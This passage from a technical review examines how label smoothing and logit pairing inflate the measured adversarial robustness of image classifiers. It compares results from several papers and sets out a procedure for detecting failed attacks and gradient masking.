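| PGD-40 | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

The MultiTargeted attack aims at a different wrong class on each restart. ODI, or output diversified initialisation, chooses starting points that produce widely differing logits. Fu and colleagues label the APGD-CE row "AA", but APGD-CE is only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and the full ensemble might have reduced accuracy further.

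The smoothed model's accuracy under ODI is 0.15%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. At least 74.68 of the 74.83 points it scores under PGD-20 therefore come from PGD-20 failing to find adversarial examples that exist. For the two adversarially trained models, accuracy under the strongest attack in the table is less than three points below accuracy under PGD-20. The smoothed model ranks first by almost 20 points under PGD-20 but last by almost 50 under ODI.

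Fu and colleagues conclude that changing the starting point helps the attack most, followed by taking larger steps and then changing the loss. The three successful attacks differ in several settings at once, including the number of restarts, so the table alone doesn't establish that order. Two other experiments support the first two parts of the ranking. In an attack that limits the total (L2) size of the change, starting from a black image instead of the original lowered the smoothed model's accuracy from 37.83% to 8.49%, but lowered the adversarially trained models' accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Larger steps greatly reduced the smoothed model's accuracy in Fu and colleagues' own 500-step L-infinity attack, and had much less effect on the other two models.

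Summers and Dinneen got a similar result by running PGD for longer. With a step size of 2/255, their smoothed ResNet-18 scored 49.4% after 5 steps, 41.7% after 10, 34.4% after 20 and 7.2% after 1,000. A PGD-AT model went from 45.3% after 20 steps to 45.2% after 1,000. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the direction of attack from the model's outputs without using its gradients. Under SPSA, the smoothed model scored 8.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, which agrees with the 7.2% from 1,000-step PGD to within sampling error.

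Even short attacks were enough to defeat label smoothing on other datasets. A smoothed model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, scored 0.9% after 10 steps and 0.2% after 20. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it scored 4.4% and 1.3%. But Fu and colleagues report 34.23% under PGD on CIFAR-100 with their larger network, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. A defence with almost no true robustness may therefore look robust under a short attack on one dataset or architecture and useless on another.

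### Smoothing with noise as a replacement for adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues proposed label smoothing as a substitute for adversarial training that needs much less computation, provided that the training images also contain random Gaussian noise. By their count, 80,000 training iterations with a seven-step PGD attack take as much computation as 640,000 iterations with smoothed labels.

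The noise is essential. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, models trained with smoothing alone scored 0.00% under a 40-step PGD attack, whether α was 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95. The best model trained with both smoothing and noise scored 83.60%, compared with 93.20% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

The reported results on CIFAR-10 look better, and the abstract claims robustness that often exceeds that of adversarial training. The table shows four of the 15 combinations of smoothing and noise, all tested against PGD-20 with a random start. The noise level σ is measured in pixel brightness on the 0 to 255 scale.

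| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95, σ = 20 | 92.88 | 43.00 | 41.29 |
| α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| α = 0.95, σ = 40, longer training | 86.12 | 46.82 | 19.27 |
| α = 0.8, σ = 30, longer training | 90.23 | 43.51 | 42.96 |
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

The model in the second row is eight points more accurate than PGD-AT under the cross-entropy attack but six points less accurate under the margin attack. A model's robust accuracy can't exceed the lower of its accuracies under the two attacks, and none of the 15 models matches PGD-AT on that lower figure.

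Shafahi and colleagues reported a 1,000-step attack only for a model trained with logit squeezing, a related penalty on large logits. Its accuracy fell to 40.94%, which they acknowledge is below that of adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen's result suggests that the same attack would also have lowered accuracy for smoothing with noise, although they trained their own model without noise. In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon later examined the combination of noise and smoothing as a case of gradient masking.

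### Why short attacks get stuck

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) propose in *Imbalanced Gradients* that label smoothing can misdirect an attack on the margin loss. Such an attack can succeed either by lowering the true logit or by raising a wrong one. Smoothing trains all the wrong logits towards the same value, which tends to flatten their slopes. The slope of the true logit then dominates the gradient, even where following it leads away from the nearest adversarial example.

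Their illustration has a single input x = 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. The true logit falls fastest to the right, so a gradient attack goes to +2, where the prediction is still correct. The wrong logit overtakes the true one only on the left, near −2.

To get around this, Ma and colleagues built the margin decomposition attack. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it uses either the true logit or the highest wrong logit alone, switching between restarts. The other 80 steps use the full margin loss. They tested the attack on a WRN-34-10 trained on clean images.

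| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Smoothed labels, α = 0.5 | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |

The last column confirms that smoothing gave no robustness, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism because the new attack also starts with steps of 2ε, and Fu and colleagues had already shown that larger steps help against smoothed models. A cleaner test used ordinary 20-step PGD on four defences that combine adversarial training with smoothing or similar techniques. Following the gradient of the highest wrong logit alone succeeded on more images than following the gradient of the full margin loss. Fu and colleagues still thought the imbalanced-gradients explanation was too absolute, and said they had not found the cause themselves.

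Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, suggest that smoothing flattens the loss only in a small neighbourhood of the training images. That would explain why attacks with large steps and distant starting points work so well. Their experiment doesn't isolate smoothing, because it also includes single-step adversarial training.

Neither account explains why the amount of smoothing affects accuracy the way it does. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, smoothing by just 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as smoothing increased. They write that the effect on the loss surface "eludes understanding".

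### A procedure for detecting failed attacks

Whatever the mechanism, these experiments suggest a sequence of tests. Each should cover both the new defence and its baseline.

1. **Check the attack itself.** Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, recommend first looking for zero or missing gradients on a small random sample of images. They also compute the loss at 100 random points very close to each image, and treat an average change of 10% or more as a sign of noisy gradients. The attack should return the best point on its path. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries returned the last point instead, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. One of these was CleverHans, which Summers and Dinneen used, so their PGD figures may be somewhat too high.
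2. **Add steps at a fixed step size.** Try 20, 100 and 1,000 steps of 2/255. Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
3. **Change the step size at a fixed number of steps.** Include some steps as large as ε or 2ε. Many papers shrink the steps as they add more, and this can hide the problem. Fu and colleagues' PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-40 could all travel the same total distance of 2ε.
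4. **Add restarts and more varied starting points.** Random restarts may not be enough. Nine of them lowered the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' logit-squeezed model by only 2.4 points, while going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered it by 8.8.
5. **Change the loss.** Use cross-entropy, the margin loss and a targeted loss such as targeted DLR.
6. **Run an attack without gradients,** such as Square Attack or SPSA, with enough queries to break an undefended model.
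7. **Transfer adversarial examples from other models.** Use an ordinary model, an adversarially trained one and a second copy of the defended model.
8. **Raise ε.** Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero once the attacker may replace the whole image.

As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack at the stated ε. The table shows how to interpret the most common patterns.

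| Pattern | What it indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy keeps falling as steps are added | The short attack had not converged | Summers and Dinneen: 34.4% at 20 steps, 7.2% at 1,000 |
| More, smaller steps raise accuracy, or one step beats many | The attack gets stuck near its starting point | Fu and colleagues: 64.01% under PGD-10, 74.83% under PGD-20 |
| Another loss gives much lower accuracy | The first loss misleads the attack | Shafahi and colleagues: 53.93% with cross-entropy, 40.68% with the margin loss |
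| A gradient-free attack beats PGD | Gradient masking | Summers and Dinneen: 8.9% under SPSA, 34.4% under PGD-20 |
| Transferred examples beat a direct attack | Gradient masking | Fu and colleagues: 8.15% transferred, 74.83% direct |
| Transferred examples do worse than a direct attack | Very little | Summers and Dinneen: 66.7% transferred, 34.4% direct |
| Long, short and gradient-free attacks agree | No sign of the failures tested for | PGD-AT in Summers and Dinneen: 45.3%, 45.2% and 45.4% |

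The two transfer results conflict, although both teams attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 model with PGD examples made on an ordinary one. Summers and Dinneen's attack was probably weaker, since it left even a second, undefended model with 26.8% accuracy, while direct PGD reduced such models to zero. Fu and colleagues' TRADES model scored 88.63% on transferred examples but only 84.92% on clean images, so the two tests may have used different images or models. Whatever explains the conflict, a failed transfer attack doesn't show that a defence works. Summers and Dinneen's smoothed model passes the usual check that direct attacks should beat transferred ones, yet a longer attack breaks it.

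AutoAttack already covers much of this list. Ma and colleagues compared it with an ensemble built around margin decomposition on 17 defences based on adversarial training. The new ensemble lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so AutoAttack had overcome nearly all of the imbalance on these models. The individual tests are still useful for finding why PGD and AutoAttack disagree.

### Diagnostics that examine the gradients

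Some diagnostics test for masking in the gradients or the loss instead of comparing accuracies. Several recent papers use them to argue that a defence is sound, but most of the diagnostics detect only one kind of failure.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks models that read marks on voting ballots, found two architectures so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their gradients to exactly zero. In a third architecture, accuracy under APGD did not change steadily as ε grew, which is the warning sign in step 8. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The standard version needs a third-highest logit, but a model that only distinguishes marked from unmarked has only two logits. A model trained with label smoothing would pass a check for zero gradients, because smoothing makes it less confident.

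*DRIFT* (2025) tests whether gradients are accurate by moving each image slightly in ten random directions and comparing the change in loss with the change that the gradient predicted. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, so *DRIFT* concludes that its defence does not mask its gradients. The test can catch broken or noisy gradients, but not the problem in Ma and colleagues' illustration, where the gradient at x = 0 is perfectly accurate and still leads the attack the wrong way.

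*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* uses two measures of how well an attack has converged. The first is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that has reached the point xₖ, with loss gradient g, it is the largest further gain that the gradient predicts within the threat model:

FOSC(xₖ) = max over δ in S of ⟨x + δ − xₖ, g⟩

For an L-infinity limit, ignoring the valid brightness range, this equals ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x, g⟩. It is zero once every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of the attack. A high FOSC or a low similarity suggests masking. In an unstable TRADES run, both measures changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 hardly changed.

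FOSC has two weaknesses for judging label smoothing. First, it grows with the size of the gradient, so a model with smaller logits can have a lower FOSC just because of their scale. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would remove this effect. Second, a low FOSC shows only that the attack has converged, possibly to a harmless point. In Ma and colleagues' illustration, the attack that ends at +2 has a FOSC of zero.

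The same paper also has a simpler rule, which flags a model if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. One CIFAR-100 model passes, with 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 24.3% under Square Attack. The rule flags another, which has 28.7% accuracy under PGD-10, 12.2% under Square Attack and only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

In *Auto-ART* (2026), Talluri builds FOSC into an automated screening tool and reports that it correctly identifies masking in 92% of the configurations it flags. An auditor also needs to know how many masked models the tool misses, which this figure doesn't measure.

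Plots and averages of the loss are weaker evidence still. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images for their logit-squeezed model and took the smoothness of the plots as a sign that the model wasn't masking gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss along 20-step PGD attacks on two adversarially trained models. It found that the final losses differed by only 0.052 on average, and concluded that the size and smoothness of the loss do not reliably show how robust a model is.

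*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, instead argues from how the attacks behaved. Transferred examples had little effect while direct attacks worked, and the results changed steadily from PGD-10 to a 100-step APGD attack. Both findings count against masking, but Summers and Dinneen's smoothed model would also have passed the transfer check, and its accuracy also fell steadily as they added steps. *Fluently Lying* leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack ensemble to future work.

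## Measuring what label smoothing adds to adversarial training

Without adversarial training, label smoothing can raise accuracy under a weak attack by tens of percentage points while leaving the model defenceless against a strong one. Adding it to adversarial training has a much smaller effect. In the most detailed test on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point, but published defences often differ by that little.

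### Gains on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues trained two networks with PGD-AT at five values of α, keeping every other setting fixed. They tested them with PGD-10, AutoAttack (AA) and RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. The table shows accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255.

| α | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AA | ResNet-18, RayS | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AA | WRN-34-10, RayS |
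|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 53.34 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 60.07 |
| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 53.71 | 56.88 | 52.74 | 59.99 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 53.66 | 57.31 | 53.00 | 60.28 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 53.59 | 57.55 | 52.70 | 61.00 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 53.40 | 57.63 | 52.71 | 60.64 |

Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 gains at most 0.73 points, at α = 0.3, and loses more than half of that gain at 0.4. WRN-34-10 gains at most 0.81, at α = 0.2. These peaks slightly overstate the benefit, since each is the best of four α values on the test set. Averaged over the four values, the gains are 0.50 points for ResNet-18 and 0.60 for WRN-34-10. Clean accuracy changes by at most 0.21 points.

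The best α depends on the attack used to measure accuracy. On WRN-34-10, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 increases accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.32 points but lowers it under AutoAttack by 0.29. Anyone who tuned α with PGD-10 alone would pick 0.4, the value Pan and Yao apply to every method in their benchmark. Under RayS, label smoothing improves accuracy by up to 0.37 points on ResNet-18 and 0.93 on WRN-34-10. Gradient masking can't explain these gains because RayS uses no gradients, but RayS is a weak attack here and leaves accuracy five to eight points higher than AutoAttack does.

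Longer attacks did not cause the collapse seen in models trained with smoothing alone. Going from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps, with the same step size and number of restarts, lowered accuracy by 1.17 points for the unsmoothed ResNet-18 and by 1.10 for the model with α = 0.4. The loss used in the attack matters more. With 1,000 steps, ten restarts and the cross-entropy loss, smoothing added up to 0.71 points. With a margin loss it added at most 0.35, and at α = 0.4 it lowered accuracy by 0.11. Pang and colleagues put the benefit at 0.5 to 1 point under strong attacks, which overstates it for the margin loss. AutoAttack finds more adversarial examples than either version of PGD, so its figures are the better estimate.

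Smoothing also slightly helped two forms of adversarial training that need less computation: FastAT, which generates training images in a single step, and FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations. With α = 0.1, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.06% to 44.50% for FastAT and from 45.66% to 45.91% for FreeAT. Under PGD-10, the gains were 0.28 and 0.36 points, respectively.

Label smoothing helps less when the training recipe already contains another helpful setting. Pang and colleagues repeated the test on WRN-34-10 with Softplus, a smooth replacement for the usual ReLU activation. Smoothing of 0.1 and 0.2 added 0.31 and 0.21 points under AutoAttack, down from 0.55 and 0.81 with ReLU. On a network twice as wide, also with Softplus, the changes were +0.02 and −0.25. An auditor therefore can't add up the gains from separate settings to estimate the effect of a whole recipe.

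### Calibration as an explanation

Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing works by calibrating the model's confidence. When a calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of them. Their adversarially trained models classify 80% to 85% of clean images correctly, but ordinary labels push them towards a probability of 100% on every training image. Smoothing with α = 0.2 lowers that target to 80% or 82%, depending on the formula.

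The target roughly matches the clean accuracy at the values of α that worked best. But Pang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, or vary it independently of smoothing to see whether robustness changed too. Better calibration alone can't be enough to improve robustness, because rescaling a trained model's logits can improve calibration without removing any adversarial examples. If calibration matters, it must be because softer targets change what the network learns during training.

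### Gains on ImageNet

Smoothing made almost no difference on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested three values of α on a vision transformer (ViT-S) and a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T). They gave each network a convolutional first stage and trained it for 50 epochs at ε = 4/255. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

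| Network | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 |

Raising the label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2 increased one network's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the other's by the same amount. Singh and colleagues normally evaluate on 5,000 images, so 0.2 points is ten images, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. By comparison, raising the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the two networks' accuracy by 6.8 and 20.0 points.

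This experiment added smoothing to a recipe that was already heavily regularised. The training images went through MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of images and their labels, so many targets were soft even at α = 0. Both networks also started from weights trained on clean images, probably with smoothing of 0.1. The results give little reason to worry if two models trained this way use different amounts of smoothing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much smoothing would add to a plain ImageNet recipe.

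### Bounded logits and targeted attacks

If smoothing helped only because it keeps logits small, then capping the logits directly should help as well. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by passing each logit z through a bounded function before computing probabilities:

g(z) = 2[zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²] − 1

where σ is the sigmoid function, and a constant γ then scales the result. Unlike the more familiar tanh, g reaches its highest and lowest values at finite z, so training has no reason to push z towards infinity. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained with PGD-AT. Both attacks are versions of APGD with five restarts. The untargeted one uses cross-entropy and the targeted one uses the DLR loss.

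| Network and attack | PGD-AT | With smoothing | With bounded logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, untargeted | 48.6 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-18, targeted | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| WRN-34-10, untargeted | 53.1 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| WRN-34-10, targeted | 51.6 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

Bounded logits look better than smoothing under the untargeted attack, with gains of 2.9 points on ResNet-18 and 2.8 on WRN-34-10. Under the targeted attack, their gain falls to 0.1 points on ResNet-18 and becomes a loss of 0.6 on WRN-34-10. Smoothing's gains shrink less, to 1.5 and 0.4 points. Smoothing also does better under Square Attack on ResNet-18, where it adds 1.1 points and bounded logits lose 0.7, but on WRN-34-10 bounded logits add 1.2 points and smoothing only 0.3.

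Kanai and colleagues conclude that regularising logits contributes to general robustness. The targeted results modestly support this for label smoothing, but not for bounded logits. Even the figures for smoothing are probably too high, because smoothing had a setting to tune, α, and plain PGD-AT had no equivalent. They trained one model for each of five values of α and chose the best value separately for each attack, so the smoothed models in different rows of the table may have different values of α.

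### Soft labels and robust overfitting

Kanai and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy, whereas Pang and colleagues chose the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. The difference matters if smoothing reduces robust overfitting, because smoothing would then show a larger benefit at a checkpoint saved after robust accuracy has started to fall.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest why soft labels might have this effect. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that relies on wheels to recognise a car also raises its score for "truck". An ordinary label penalises any probability given to "truck". Early in training, the shared feature still lowers the loss on balance, because it rules out frogs and birds. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only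 by dropping such features and relying on details specific to each class.

To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features behind each pair of classes were on adversarial images, and added up the similarities. In a run at ε = 8/255, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. Robust accuracy at the same three points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. With knowledge distillation, where the labels come from another model's predictions, the total hardly fell between the most robust checkpoint and the last.

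They also prove a result for label smoothing in a simplified three-class setting. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A linear model puts weight w₁ on the class's own feature and w₂ on the shared ones. Adversarial training sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds a threshold, even though a positive w₂ would make the model more robust. Smoothing raises the threshold, and below the new threshold it gives a larger w₂.

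The theorem is consistent with this explanation, but it may have little bearing on smoothing with real images. In the simplified setting, every pair of classes is equally similar, so the wrong classes should get equal probability. On CIFAR-10, smoothing gives "frog" as much probability as "truck" when the image shows a car. Distillation, which the experiments on soft labels used, can give "truck" a higher probability. Wei and colleagues cite a rise from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 from that method. Most of this gain probably comes from avoiding overfitting, since 48% is close to what their ordinary run reached at its best checkpoint.

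Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, instead attribute overfitting to a minority of difficult training images. Their networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images when those images were in the training set, and 0% when they were not, which suggests memorisation. Removing the hardest 10,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. Smoothing the labels of only the hard images also made the model more robust, while smoothing those of only the easy images made it less robust. If both effects occur under uniform smoothing, they would partly cancel out.

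Their results for uniform smoothing are mixed. They added it at epoch 90, shortly before the learning rate first dropped, and tested at ε = 8/255 with PGD and with A³, a stronger attack that adapts its random starting points. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | PGD-AT, PGD | PGD-AT, A³ | TRADES, PGD | TRADES, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.76 | +0.19 | +0.26 | −0.06 |
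| CIFAR-100 | +0.44 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| SVHN | +13.32 | +3.24 | +0.51 | −1.09 |
| STL-10 | −0.83 | −1.07 | +1.62 | +0.83 |

Under A³, smoothing helps in four cases and hurts in four. For TRADES, it hurts on three of the four datasets, although it appears to help on all four under PGD. This may be because smoothing changes only the clean-image part of the TRADES loss.

PGD can overstate the benefit of label smoothing even when the model is adversarially trained. On SVHN, smoothing raised PGD-AT's score by 13 points under PGD but by only about three under A³, a stronger attack. The unsmoothed model already scored 17.7 points higher under PGD than under A³, and smoothing widened that gap to 27.8.

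### Defences with built-in soft targets

Some defences soften the labels as part of the method. Lee and colleagues propose difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which smooths hard images more than easy ones. For the first 90 epochs, the program counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image and rescales the counts to a difficulty s between 0 and 1. The true class then gets the target

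1 − (1 − λ)s

so the easiest image keeps an ordinary label and the hardest gets λ. Here λ is the probability left on the true class, not the amount taken away, so λ = 0.9 corresponds to smoothing of 0.1. The paper's text spreads the remainder over all classes, but its algorithm divides it among the wrong ones.

DPLS raised accuracy under A³ by 1.11 to 6.81 points across all eight combinations of dataset and training method. The comparison with uniform smoothing is well designed because both methods use the same average amount of smoothing and differ only in where they apply it. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, DPLS scored 54.03% and uniform smoothing scored 51.99%, a two-point gap that the average amount of smoothing can't explain. On SVHN, however, DPLS raised accuracy by 23.65 points under PGD but only 6.81 under A³, so its true effect there may be even smaller.

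Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS with other soft-label remedies for robust overfitting. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling train the model on running averages of its own predictions. Each row below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a PGD-AT model on CIFAR-10.

| Method | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| Self-adaptive training | 57.52 | 52.94 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 57.93 | 53.49 |
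| Temporal ensembling | 58.31 | 52.84 |
| DPLS | 58.14 | 53.98 |
| DPLS with weight averaging | 60.07 | 55.91 |

Of the four methods without extras, temporal ensembling is the most accurate under PGD but the least accurate under A³. Weight averaging is another confounder, because distillation uses it and plain DPLS doesn't. When both use it, the lead of DPLS grows from 0.49 to 2.42 points. The gain from DPLS also depends on the rest of the training method. DPLS raised accuracy under A³ by only 0.55 points when added to adversarial weight perturbation, a defence that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

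An average over all images can also hide which classes benefit. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) examines whether giving some classes softer labels than others can make robustness more even between classes. Such a method could reduce the differences between classes without raising average robustness.

Feature scattering is harder to assess because it changes more than the labels. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) craft training images without using labels, by perturbing a whole batch together according to the relations between its images. Pang and colleagues' survey also lists a batch size of 60 and a weight decay of 0.0002 for this method, compared with 128 and 0.0005 in their own baseline. To isolate the effect of soft targets, a researcher would have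 to train the defence with ordinary labels and the baseline with the defence's soft labels. Adversarial interpolation, which blends images and labels during training, needs the same two controls.

### When smoothing can change a ranking

Label smoothing changes the ranking of two models if its effect on one is larger than the gap between them. Retraining the unsmoothed model with the other model's α and smoothing formula tests this directly.

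Without retraining, an auditor can use a rough rule for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, for α up to 0.4 and results under AutoAttack:

- **A lead below 1 point** could come entirely from unmatched smoothing.
- **A lead of 1 to 2 points** probably doesn't, but the 1.5 points that Kanai and colleagues measured on ResNet-18 make retraining worthwhile.
- **A lead above 2 points** needs another explanation.

These thresholds are based on few experiments, most of them single training runs, so a measured gain of half a point from label smoothing may be partly noise.

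Even so, the gains are large enough to reorder close rankings. Three neighbouring entries in the AutoAttack ranking that Pang and colleagues reproduce scored 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%, and a typical gain of half a point would move the third above the other two. The order of TRADES and PGD-AT in the matched comparison is less easily changed. TRADES leads by 1.64 points, and giving only PGD-AT the best value of α would halve that lead.

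The rule doesn't apply to PGD results or to other datasets. On SVHN, even a 3-point lead under a strong attack needs to be checked against a retrained baseline.

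## Separating the effect of logit pairing from smaller logits

Label smoothing is a named setting in a training recipe, so an auditor knows to look for it. A new loss term can have a similar effect on the logits even if its stated purpose is different. The best-studied case is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. If a model trained with ALP scores higher, the cause may be the pairing, the smaller logits that come with it, the mix of clean and adversarial training images, the strength of the training attack, or a test attack that fails.

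### The ImageNet claim and the models behind it

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for ALP on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own baseline. Both were InceptionV3 networks trained on the same mixture of clean and adversarial images. A ResNet-101 trained with ALP reached 30.2%. In the paper's abstract, the improvement is measured from 1.5%, which is the accuracy of an older defence, not the matched baseline. Each test attack targeted one chosen wrong class and took at most ten steps.

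A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported that a targeted attack of up to 1,000 steps reduced an ALP model's accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced it to 0.1%. In the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. The attack needed more steps against the ALP model than against an undefended one, but at this ε the accuracy of both fell to near zero.

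However, the 27.9% came from a different model. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a released model, but Kannan and colleagues told them privately that the published figures came from unreleased models. The accompanying code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, identifies the released model as a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) points out that this model's classification loss used only clean images, whereas the original paper mainly recommends a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues attacked another released model, fine-tuned on the smaller Tiny ImageNet dataset, and lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

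Xie and Yuille came closest to the original conditions. They trained a ResNet-101 on mixed batches with the settings listed in the ALP paper. It scored 38.1% under PGD-10 but 2.1% under PGD-2000.

| Test | Network | Images in the classification loss | Attack steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | InceptionV3 | Clean and adversarial | Up to 10 | 27.9 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-v2-50, small images | Clean | Up to 1,000 | 0.6 |
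| Mosbach and colleagues | ResNet-50-v2, Tiny ImageNet | Clean | 400, with 100 restarts | 3.6 |
| Xie and Yuille | ResNet-101 | Clean and adversarial | 2,000 | 2.1 |

The last row is the best evidence that the original claim was wrong, because it matches both the recommended training variant and one of the original architectures.

The 3.9% baseline is also doubtful. When Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on mixed batches against a ten-step attack, it scored 56.6% under PGD-10 without pairing and 47.3% with it. Pairing lowered accuracy by nine points under this short attack, whereas Kannan and colleagues reported a gain of 24. Kannan and colleagues' set of test attacks was probably somewhat stronger, but Xie and Yuille's ResNet-101 beat the published ALP figure for that network by only eight points, so the difference in attacks can hardly explain a baseline of 3.9%. Perhaps the baseline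 trained badly under the original settings, but this is a guess, because Xie and Yuille didn't train a model without pairing under those settings.

### Two shrinking terms and one pairing term

Write a for the logits of a clean image and b for those of its adversarial version. Summers and Dinneen expand the squared penalty:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

The terms ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² shrink the logits of each image separately. Only the inner product a·b compares the two images.

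For example, suppose there are two classes, with a = (4, 0) and b = (1, 3), so the attack has changed the prediction from the first class to the second. The penalty is 16 − 8 + 10 = 18. Halving all the logits gives (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), which reduces the penalty to 4.5, but the attack still changes the prediction. In general, multiplying all logits by γ multiplies the penalty by γ², so training can always lower it by shrinking γ unless the two sets of logits are already identical. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking, because it is low only when the logits of different classes differ.

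The split is less clean than it looks. The term −2a·b rewards larger logits when a and b point in similar directions, and when a = b the three terms cancel, whatever the size of the logits. An equivalent form separates size from direction more clearly:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between a and b. The factor 1 − cos φ measures how much the two images disagree about the relative scores of the classes, regardless of scale. A loss that used only this factor would pair the logits without shrinking them.

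Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that need less computation and no adversarial images. Clean logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. For independent images, the expected squared distance is twice the total variance of the logits, so clean logit pairing penalises their spread. They had intended it as a control, to see how much ALP depended on matching each image with its own adversarial version. Its scores were surprisingly high, which led them to try logit squeezing, which penalises ‖a‖² directly. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing scored 86.4% on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. They did not combine the two, which would have tested whether smaller logits explained ALP's gain.

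*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) treats penalties of this kind as one family. For a classifier with two classes and a single logit z, each adds a convex function f(z) that is the same for z and −z. For label smoothing, f(z) = log(2 + 2cosh z), and for logit squeezing, f(z) = z². The two length terms in ALP also have this form, but the inner product doesn't, because it depends on two images.

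### Logit squeezing as a control

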